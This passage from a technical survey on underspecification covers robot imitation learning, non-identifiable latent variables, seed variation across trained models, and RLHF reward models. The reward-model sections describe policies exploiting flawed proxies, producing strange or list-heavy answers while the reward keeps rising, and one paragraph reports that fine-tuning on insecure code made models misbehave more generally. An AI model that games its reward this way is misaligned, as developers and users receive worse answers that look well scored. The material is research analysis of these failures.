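Suppose there are four actions, and the demonstrator chose the same one all three times that a state occurred. Cloning gives that action a probability of 1, while the formula gives it 4/7 and each of the others 1/7. After 300 identical choices, the formula gives 99% and 0.3%. The final policy mixes a small share of this average into the cloned policy. It keeps the cloned policy's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor. For rare actions, its γ is roughly 1/(A + H), where H is the number of time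 steps. No policy with the same guarantee can have a γ much above 1/A.

Robot actions are continuous, so the practical method, PostBC, replaces the counts with an estimate.

1. Train many predictors of the demonstrator's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree in each state.
3. Add random noise to the recorded actions in proportion to this disagreement, and train the policy to imitate the result.

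The table shows success rates in simulation and on a real robot arm, before and after further training. In this further training, the robot first practised with the policy, and a second network learned from the outcomes to estimate the value of each action. The robot then sampled several actions from the policy at every step and took the one with the highest estimate. "Equal noise" is a version of cloning with the same amount of noise in every state.

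| Task | Cloning, before | PostBC, before | Cloning, after | Equal noise, after | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can (simulated) | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square (simulated) | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| 16 Libero kitchen tasks (simulated) | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |
| Put corn in pot (real) | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | – | 13 of 20 |
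| Pick up banana (real) | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | – | 16 of 20 |

In simulation, cloning and PostBC perform about equally well before the second stage, so success before that stage does little to predict success after it. On the Libero tasks, adding uniform noise accounts for 11 of the 27 points that PostBC gains over cloning, and fitting the noise to the uncertainty accounts for the rest. The real-robot policies learned from only ten demonstrations and 100 practice attempts per task. Their gains are large, but 20 trials give only a rough estimate of the size.

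A further test on Lift varied which policy was used for practice and which supplied the actions to choose from at the end. Practising with the cloned policy and then choosing among PostBC's actions gave 82.7% success, about the same as using PostBC for both, while the reverse gave only 29.4%. With this kind of second stage, PostBC's benefit comes from the wider choice of actions at the end, and it does not appear to collect more useful experience.

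Wagenmaker and colleagues see their work as complementary to that of Chen and colleagues. Both argue that a policy must keep good behaviour within reach of sampling, and that fitting the data well does not guarantee this. But Chen and colleagues average over whole responses, so they can ignore a small share of responses that the data did not reveal. Wagenmaker and colleagues require every action to be within reach in every state, because they study robots with few demonstrations, where the missing share can decide whether a task succeeds. Rescaling the gradients would not help, because the cloned policy already fits the demonstrations exactly.

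### Longer training on the same demonstrations

*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026), a later robot study, links the loss of coverage to overfitting. It tracked policies throughout training on 200 demonstrations per task. The share of starting positions from which a robot succeeded at least once in many attempts peaked early and then fell, while the average success rate of a single attempt kept rising or levelled off.

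Average success can rise while the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts falls, because success becomes concentrated on the easier starting positions. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 10% from another. Its average success rate is 30%, and its chance of at least one success in ten attempts, averaged over the two positions, is 83%. If further training changes the rates to 70% and 0%, the average success rate rises to 35%, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts drops to 50%.

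To find the cause, Sun and colleagues trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations. The policies' predictions at first became more alike, then diverged as each policy fitted the peculiarities of its own set. This suggests that the cause was too little data. The graph model, by contrast, lost coverage even though it never ran out of new examples.

The loss of coverage affected later training. On a simulated threading task, Sun and colleagues took an early and a final checkpoint with similar average success and retrained a policy on the successful attempts of each. The policy based on the early checkpoint succeeded 37.1% of the time in one attempt and 88.6% within 32 attempts, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for the policy based on the final checkpoint. But when a much earlier checkpoint had better coverage and lower average success, the better choice depended on the task and on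 how much reinforcement learning followed.

Sun and colleagues also tested PostBC. It preserved coverage better than ordinary cloning but lowered average success on some tasks, a drop that Wagenmaker and colleagues had not found. This is probably because PostBC changes the recorded action but not the observation, so the two may no longer match. Sun and colleagues' own method generates new pairs of observations and actions. In simulation, it prevented the late loss of coverage without lowering average success.

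### When good coverage is not enough

A policy that keeps good behaviour within reach can still fail to improve. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that the REINFORCE algorithm is not guaranteed to learn efficiently, even when it starts from a model with good coverage. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to preserve what it can already do, but this does not guarantee efficient learning either. The paper calls the problem coverage collapse. In such a case, the failure lies in the optimisation during reinforcement learning rather than in the imitation stage before it.

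## Latent representations that likelihood cannot tell apart

A skill label is a latent variable, and the same difficulty arises when researchers infer other latent variables, such as the factors behind a collection of images. Statisticians call a latent variable model identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as renaming them. If a model is not identifiable, several interpretations of the latent variables have equal likelihood, however much data the learner has.

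### Infinitely many ways to mix the factors

Suppose each image in a collection shows a square, and the images differ only in the square's size and brightness, which vary independently. A representation of the images is disentangled if changing one of these factors changes only one entry of the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a representation from the images alone, without further assumptions about the model and the data.

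Two Gaussian factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ (size) and z₂ (brightness) be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A decoder that rotates u back to z and then draws the square as before produces each image with the same probability as the original model. But raising u₁ alone makes the square both larger and brighter. Other rotation angles give other models with the same likelihood, so there are infinitely many.

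The general proof extends this to any number of independent continuous factors:

1. Replace each factor with its cumulative probability, which has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the list of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. Like the rotation, this mixes every factor into every new variable but leaves them independent standard Gaussians.
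4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

The result has the same distribution as the original factors, but each of its entries depends on all of them. A decoder that reverses the procedure gives the same distribution of images. Since a learner has only the images, it cannot determine which set of factors produced them. Locatello and colleagues add that recovering the original factors may still be feasible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit.

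### Choosing among 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. They used six methods, each of which modifies the ELBO to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method at six strengths of this modification, with 50 random seeds per strength. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest.

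The rotation suggests one reason the method mattered so little. Several methods penalise statistical dependence between latent dimensions, but u₁ and u₂ are as independent as z₁ and z₂, so this penalty cannot favour the intended pair. Local optima may also explain some of the variation, since different seeds may reach different values of the objective.

Good models were hard to identify without labels, because neither the ELBO nor the reconstruction error was consistently related to disentanglement. The researchers then used labels to choose a method and regularisation strength, and compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen one. The model with the chosen settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the data set and disentanglement measure stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is little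 better than chance.

The scores were also poor predictors of usefulness on the downstream task, which was to predict the true factors from the representation. Models with higher scores did better on several versions of a data set of simple shapes, but this relationship was weak or absent on most of the other data sets. Higher scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is weak evidence against disentanglement, because the methods seldom produced well-disentangled models. In a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 models and eight data sets.

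### The same ELBO with a full or an empty latent variable

Rotation changes how a latent variable arranges information. Alemi and colleagues show that the ELBO can also leave open how much information it holds. They split the ELBO into the distortion D, which is the reconstruction loss, and the rate R, which is the KL term, as Kobayashi and colleagues later did for the metacontroller. For data x and a latent variable z, with averages over the data and the encoder q,

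D = −E[log p(x | z)] and R = E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))].

The ELBO is −(D + R). If H is the entropy of the data and I the information that z carries about x, then

H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

It follows that D + R is at least H. A sufficiently flexible model can reach this limit at any point on the line D = H − R. Lowering R by one nat along this line raises D by one nat, so the ELBO stays at −H. The line runs from models in which z stores everything and reconstruction is perfect to models in which z stores nothing and the decoder produces the data without using it.

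In all three tied decompositions of the four-demonstration example, the skill labels fully identify the demonstration, so the rate is 1.39 nats and the distortion is 0. A single policy conditioned on its earlier actions could also produce each demonstration with probability 1/4, without any skill labels. Its rate is 0 and its distortion is 1.39 nats, so its ELBO is the same as theirs.

When the latent variable z carries no information about the data x, the distribution of z given x equals the prior. Researchers call this posterior collapse. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that it happens exactly when the trained model gives the data the same likelihood for every value of z. This follows from Bayes' rule alone, since observing x leaves the probability of z unchanged if and only if p(x | z) does not depend on z. A more accurate encoder would therefore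 not help, because even the exact posterior equals the prior.

Alemi and colleagues first tested this on data made by adding noise to a hidden variable with two values, one of which occurred 70% of the time. The data carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable. A flexible model trained on the ELBO matched the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same model to minimise distortion at a target rate of 0.5 nats. It matched the data equally well and recovered the two hidden groups in nearly the right proportions. Dozens of random starts gave essentially the same results. Since both models fitted the data, the first model's nearly empty latent variable was not a failure of optimisation.

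They trained 12 architectures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, in 209 runs with different weights β on the rate. The table shows four runs of one architecture with a powerful decoder.

| β | Rate | Distortion | ELBO | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 | Nearly every pixel |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 | The digit and its individual style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 | The digit and the width of its strokes |
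| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 | Nothing |

The ELBOs of the last two models differ by only 0.3 nats, but the last model ignored its input and reconstructed an 8 as a 3. The best ELBO in all 209 runs, −80.2, came from a model with a rate of zero. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, 14 models had ELBOs within about 0.8 nats of the best, but their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats.

Alemi and colleagues recommend a β below 1 for models that ignore their latent variable, as OPAL does for skills. This works in practice because real models are not perfectly flexible. On the line D = H − R, which perfectly flexible models can reach, the weighted loss D + βR equals H − (1 − β)R. This loss is lowest when the latent variable stores everything if β is below 1, and nothing if β is above 1. Only a target rate, which someone has to choose, can select a point in between. The target sets the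 amount of information but not how it is represented, since rotating the latent variables along with the encoder and decoder changes neither R nor D.

### What restores a unique answer

An extra observed variable, such as a group label, can rule out the rotation. Suppose the squares come in two labelled groups. Both factors have variance 1 in the first group, as before, but size has variance 4 in the second. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ in the second group is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are not independent there. If the model requires the factors to be independent within each group, the only rotations and reflections it still allows are those that swap the factors or reverse their signs.

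*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extends this idea to nonlinear decoders, which require richer variation. The extra variable may be a label, a time index, the history of a sequence or a second kind of recording, such as a video's sound.

Another remedy is to restrict the decoder. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) restates the classical result that independent factors are identifiable if the decoder is linear and the factors are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other to be near zero, so the rotated factors are dependent. The general proof of non-identifiability avoids this dependence by transforming the factors nonlinearly before and after the rotation, which a linear decoder cannot undo.

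Interventions, or recordings from environments that work differently, provide similar variation. The latent variables then no longer have to be independent and can influence one another. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) concludes that changes across environments can identify these variables if the model restricts what may change. With a very general decoder, *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers which latent variables influence which, but an estimated variable may still be mixed with some of its direct causes.

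An agent can also create the variation itself. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove that practising diverse skills can identify the features of an environment up to a linear transformation, provided that each skill can be inferred from the changes of state it causes. The agent knows which skills it used because it draws them itself, whereas in recorded demonstrations the skills are unknown.

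These theorems remove underspecification but not the other failures. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the conditions for the 2019 method's guarantee, including unlimited data, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, and training that finds the global optimum. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) notes that much of the theory on causally related latent variables also concerns the limit of infinite data.

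### Theorems about actions, regimes and options

Discrete labels can still be ambiguous. The labels in the four-demonstration example are discrete, and three decompositions tie. Discreteness does remove some ambiguity, since a finite set of labels cannot be rotated by 45 degrees. According to *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), some models with discrete latent variables are identifiable up to reordering, even when the data depend on those variables in highly nonlinear ways.

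Even a label for a single time step can be ambiguous. Suppose a robot in some state ends up left or right equally often, and the recordings do not show its actions. It may be choosing equally between one action that always leads left and one that always leads right, or between two unreliable actions, one leading left three times in four and the other leading right three times in four. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that recordings from one demonstrator are not, in general, enough to distinguish such cases. If the recordings show who acted, and the demonstrators choose differently enough, the actions become identifiable within each state up to relabelling. Further continuity conditions make the labels consistent across states.

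*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, by Lachapelle (2025), analyses codes that help predict the next video frame, as in LAPA. Two degenerate solutions match the ends of Alemi and colleagues' line. An unrestricted code can simply copy the next frame, and if the demonstrator always does the same thing in a given state, the decoder can ignore the code. A code may also mean "left" in one state and "right" in another. Lachapelle proves that a discrete code has a consistent meaning, and distinguishes all the actions, under four conditions:

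- The next frame depends continuously on the current one for each action.
- Different actions always have different effects.
- The states in which the demonstrator takes a given action form one connected region.
- The regions of any two actions overlap.

The encoder must also vary continuously with the frames and, at the optimum, assign one code with certainty. The code therefore cannot change within a connected region, so its meaning stays the same throughout that region. This helps explain why discrete codes work well in practice.

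For behaviour that lasts several steps, the closest results concern time series that switch between hidden regimes. In *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies*, Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues (2026) prove that the data can determine the number of regimes and how each one behaves, up to relabelling. They build on a 1968 theorem that a mixture is identifiable if and only if its possible components are linearly independent. Different Gaussian distributions satisfy this condition, which is why the proof assumes Gaussian noise. Distributions over the left-or-right outcomes above do not, because mixing two of them gives another of the same kind.

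In *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026) allow regime switches to depend on the state, as an option's stopping rule does. This requires more assumptions. In some part of the state space, every regime must be more likely to continue than to stop, and each must sometimes produce a stretch of data that clearly distinguishes it from the others. These conditions would suit long, distinctive skills better than short or similar ones. However, the theorem describes how states evolve and does not cover policies that choose actions.

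Zhang and Paschalidis (2020) study options themselves in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*. They prove that an EM algorithm, of which DDO is a gradient-based variant, can get arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's true parameters with enough data. The proof requires finite sets of states, actions and options, policies of a known form, and a starting point near the true parameters. It also assumes that each update has a unique best solution, which they call identifiability, and that the updates move closer to the true parameters. They could not verify this last assumption even in their own example with four states and two options, where some runs ended at poor solutions. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm can find the right options when it starts near them, but not that the demonstrations rule out every other set of options.

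*Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*, by Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024), instead treats a subgoal as something that selects which actions appear in the data, and gives statistical tests for whether such a selection exists. The tests do not determine where one subtask ends and the next begins, so the method adds a preference for the fewest options that explain the data without ambiguity. In the four-demonstration example, where skills are fixed lists of actions, this preference would favour the two routines over three single steps or four whole demonstrations. If only AA and BB were recorded, two routines would tie with two whole demonstrations, unless a limit on length ruled out the whole demonstrations.

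Even if options were proven to be fully identifiable, a method that identified them would recover the demonstrator's skills, which may not be the best ones for a new task. If the demonstrator in the example had used four skills, each covering a whole demonstration, a perfect method would return those four, even though the routines make ABA much easier to learn.

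## Predictors and reward models that match in testing and differ in use

Models with the same likelihood can make the same predictions about the data and differ only in their latent variables. Two models can also get the same test score while making different predictions, if their predictions differ mainly on inputs that the test leaves out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made "underspecification" a common name for this problem.

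### Equal scores from one pipeline

Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with nearly the same held-out score. If those models behave differently on other data, the pipeline may return one that fails in use, even though it could have returned one that works.

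They separate this from structural failure, where the objective is misspecified. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things a doctor knows that the photograph does not show, so the best-scoring model has to use them, but they would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient. Retraining this classifier would produce the same fault every time, whereas an underspecified pipeline can produce a different fault with each run.

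A model of an epidemic shows an almost exact tie. Of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. With β as the transmission rate and D as the average number of days a person stays infectious, infections change at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this rate but not β or D separately. The three pairs of β and D in the table all give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The peaks were calculated by hand from the standard formula 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

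| Days infectious, D | Transmission rate, β | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early counts, the predicted peak depended on the starting value they gave D in the fit. Later counts or a separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious would improve the prediction, but more precise early counts would hardly help.

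### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can write down the tied solutions of a large neural network in this way, so D'Amour and colleagues look for them by experiment:

1. Train the same pipeline several times, changing only an arbitrary choice. This is usually the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and often the order of the data.
2. Confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal.
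3. Compare the models on stress tests, which check something that the intended use requires. A stress test may score subgroups separately, change the source or quality of the inputs, or alter one detail of an input to see whether the output changes.

The evidence for underspecification is variation in performance between the models, not a drop that they all share. The variation must be large, hard to predict from the held-out score and greater than chance would produce.

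For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the time, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
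| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Accuracy varied about 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on the held-out photographs. But pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and the random seed changed that drop by only a few points either way.

Their medical cases include a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test, and sample size did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new camera.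 The standard test could not have shown a clinic with the new camera which copy to use.

The seed used in pretraining can also matter. D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to build 100 models that identify whom a pronoun refers to. They did five pretraining runs and fine-tuned the result of each 20 times. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But the correlation between how differently a model treated male and female pronouns for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike.

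### Repeated training runs since 2025

Those models are now of historical interest, and later studies have found more mixed results. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Individual answers were less stable. On two sets of science questions, models of the same size agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

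Larger language models seem to differ less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds become more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest models never do. Predictions of rare words stay less consistent across seeds than predictions of common ones.

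Whether a model learns some abilities depends on its random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on sentences that fit two different grammar rules. With one mixture of training data, models trained with some seeds scored 0% on new sentences where the rules disagree, while others scored 80–100%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar splits on ordinary language tasks and finds that larger models are more likely to succeed.

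Pretraining very large models repeatedly takes more compute than most researchers have, but fine-tuning takes less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on insecure code makes models misbehave more generally, using two seeds for each model. For three of the 11 models in its results, including one with 671 billion parameters, the effect was significant with one seed but not the other, though one of the three missed significance only narrowly (p = 0.051). The results do not show that the two versions of each model had equal held-out scores.

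In medical imaging, *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) gives a counterexample to large seed effects. Three fine-tuned copies of a retinal model scored between 0.827 and 0.837 at detecting glaucoma (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All three fell to about 0.7 when the test compared only eyes of similar age, so the seed does not explain the drop. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) suggests that the training objective affects how much the seed matters. Chest X-ray models that were trained on labels and differed only in seed mostly differed in which images they represented as similar, while models trained without labels differed much less.

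### What human comparisons leave open

The same problem is more serious for reward models, because developers train other models to score well on them. A reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to an answer y given a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to human choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce answers with high rewards.

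The usual fit is by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Training maximises the total log-probability of the recorded choices. The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards for the same prompt, so adding any function C(x) of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change it. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. The comparisons therefore can't determine C(x), however many are collected.

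This tie is harmless when a developer uses a single reward model. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best, and in reinforcement learning it adds only a constant that the policy cannot affect. The tie can do harm when a developer combines several models. Suppose one model gives answers A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. A cautious rule that scores each answer by its lower reward gives A 0 and B 1, so B ranks higher. If the second model's rewards were both 5 higher, its likelihood would be the same, but A would score 2 and B 1, so A would rank higher. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a small penalty that pushes the two rewards in each recorded pair towards a sum of zero.

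No such penalty settles the rewards for answers unlike any in the recorded comparisons. Those depend on how the network extrapolates.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models disagree about such answers. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks. Within each task, the 25 largest models, which had 3 billion parameters, were nearly equally accurate on held-out data: 71.4% ± 0.8 for judging summaries, 69.2% ± 0.6 for judging the helpfulness of replies, and 91.3% ± 0.5 for checking summaries for factual errors. The models for the last task learned from direct labels instead of comparisons.

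Each reward model then chose the best of several answers from a language model. As expected, it rated its own choices higher than other reward models did. Reward models from a different pretraining run rated those choices much lower than models from the same run did. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time when choosing from 16. Some of those answers may have been equally good, so this disagreement alone does not show harm. But reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the language model could move far from its starting point.

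### How a tie becomes a bad target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. It describes proxy objectives, where pursuing the score eventually leads away from the purpose. An underspecified objective, by contrast, allows bad solutions without favouring them.

RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons and then uses it as the objective for a second optimisation, so underspecification in the first step can produce a bad proxy for the second. Suppose a language model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a poor one 49% of the time and a strange, useless one 1% of the time, and the human comparisons include only good and poor answers. Two reward models score good answers 1 and poor answers 0, so they tie exactly on likelihood and held-out accuracy. They differ on strange answers, which model 1 scores 0 and model 2 scores 2. The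 system samples several answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

| Answers sampled | Good answer returned, model 1 | Good answer returned, model 2 | Average reward according to model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 94% | 90% | 0.98 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 85% | 1.15 |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 53% | 1.47 |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 8% | 1.92 |

Optimising answers slightly against model 2 improves them, but optimising heavily has disastrous results even though the reward keeps rising. Fitting the reward model was an underspecified problem, so an arbitrary factor such as the random seed may have determined which of the two models training produced. Choosing answers with model 2 is a misspecified problem, because the answer it scores highest is a strange one. Including strange answers in the comparisons would prevent this, but adding more comparisons of good and poor answers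 would not.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same pattern in reinforcement learning. As the language model scored better on its training objective, its reward from a larger, separate reward model sometimes fell. A penalty for moving away from the original language model can limit this decline, but it also limits useful changes and does not correct the reward model.

### Why ensembles help only in part

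An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their rewards. If one model in five had the flaw in the invented example, the average reward for a strange answer would be 0.4, and a good answer would still score higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. On the summary task, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed and 90% for those whose members differed in the pretraining seed. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A second judge, a separate language model, also favoured ensembles but detected more cases where further optimisation made answers worse.

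Averaging an ensemble of reward models cannot remove errors that all its members share. After training with an ensemble, about half of the helpful replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that suits the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

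These shared errors probably have more than one cause. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so the data contained a preference that optimisation could exaggerate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise finds that reward models often rely too heavily on superficial features that are unevenly distributed in their training data. But the human choices showed no preference for lists. The data may not have determined how to score lists, and most of the reward models may have learned the same preference because they had the same architecture and similar pretraining. Changing the seed cannot reveal underspecification when every run resolves it in the same way, which is one reason the test used by D'Amour and colleagues underestimates it.

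Reward models can also differ because of the base model they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Those built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, and those built on Gemma towards words about communion, meaning connection with others. More preference data narrowed the gap, so too little data was part of the problem, but a substantial difference could remain even with very large datasets.

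### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice with Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that explain their choices in writing. Their accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The same language model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but when trained with RRM-32B, its performance collapsed while its reward continued to rise.

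They attribute this to RRM-32B often choosing the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, this was true of 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the models trained with them, compared with 0.95 for a score that also required the right reason.

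The contrast seems to depend heavily on the one collapse. Lai and colleagues list full results for the six other reward models. Calculated by hand from those results, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a fairly good guide among similar models, but it did not predict the most important failure.

A reward model can also be perfectly accurate and still make training slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. If two answers are equally likely, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 rank them just as rewards of 1 and 0 do, but the variance of the reward is 0.0001 instead of 0.25. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that score above average, and the updates are tiny when the scores barely differ. Razin and colleagues prove that the time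 needed for a given improvement grows as the variance shrinks.

The main experiment used a strong reward model to stand in for human preferences. A reward model that always agreed with it, but had a low variance of 0.111, improved the language model much more slowly than one with a variance of 0.630 that ranked only 66% of the language model's answers correctly. The slow improvement is a failure of optimisation, not of the objective. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where less accurate reward models stop helping sooner and may start to do harm. It matters more when the system picks the best of several answers, because a perfectly accurate reward model is then always the best choice.

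The best reward model also depends on the language model it trains, because a reward model can give widely varying rewards to one language model's likely answers and nearly identical rewards to another's. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reinforcement learning results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins. Its benchmark could identify weak reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. For reward models that follow individual users' preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that the rank correlation between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results was 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. Benchmark accuracy, like reconstruction error in robot action codes, can thus help identify poor models, but a good value is not enough to decide which model to use.

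### The same tie in skills, classifiers and reward models

The three cases differ in what is equal and in when the difference appears.

| Case | What is equal | What differs | When the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills in the four-demonstration example | Likelihood of the recordings, exactly | Which pieces of behaviour an agent can reuse | When a new task needs other combinations |
| Image classifiers | Held-out accuracy, approximately | Predictions on unusual inputs | When the inputs change |
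| Reward models | Accuracy on held-out comparisons, approximately | Rewards for unusual answers | When a language model learns to produce such answers |

Under a history-dependent prior, the three sets of skills make identical predictions, so no stress test of those predictions could distinguish them. Classifiers and reward models that match in testing do differ in their outputs on other inputs, so a tester who chose the right inputs could find the difference before the models are used.

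Poor skills slow an agent down but leave the task's reward unchanged, whereas a flawed reward model changes which policy counts as best. Better optimisation then makes the outcome worse. Because the language model is rewarded for finding answers with high scores, it tends to produce answers that the reward model scores wrongly.

### The objection that everything is underspecified

One can object that the term "underspecification" explains little because every learning problem is underspecified in some respect. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many models fit the same data about equally well, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces this observation back to at least 1989. Rotated latent variables and language models with equal pretraining loss are further examples.

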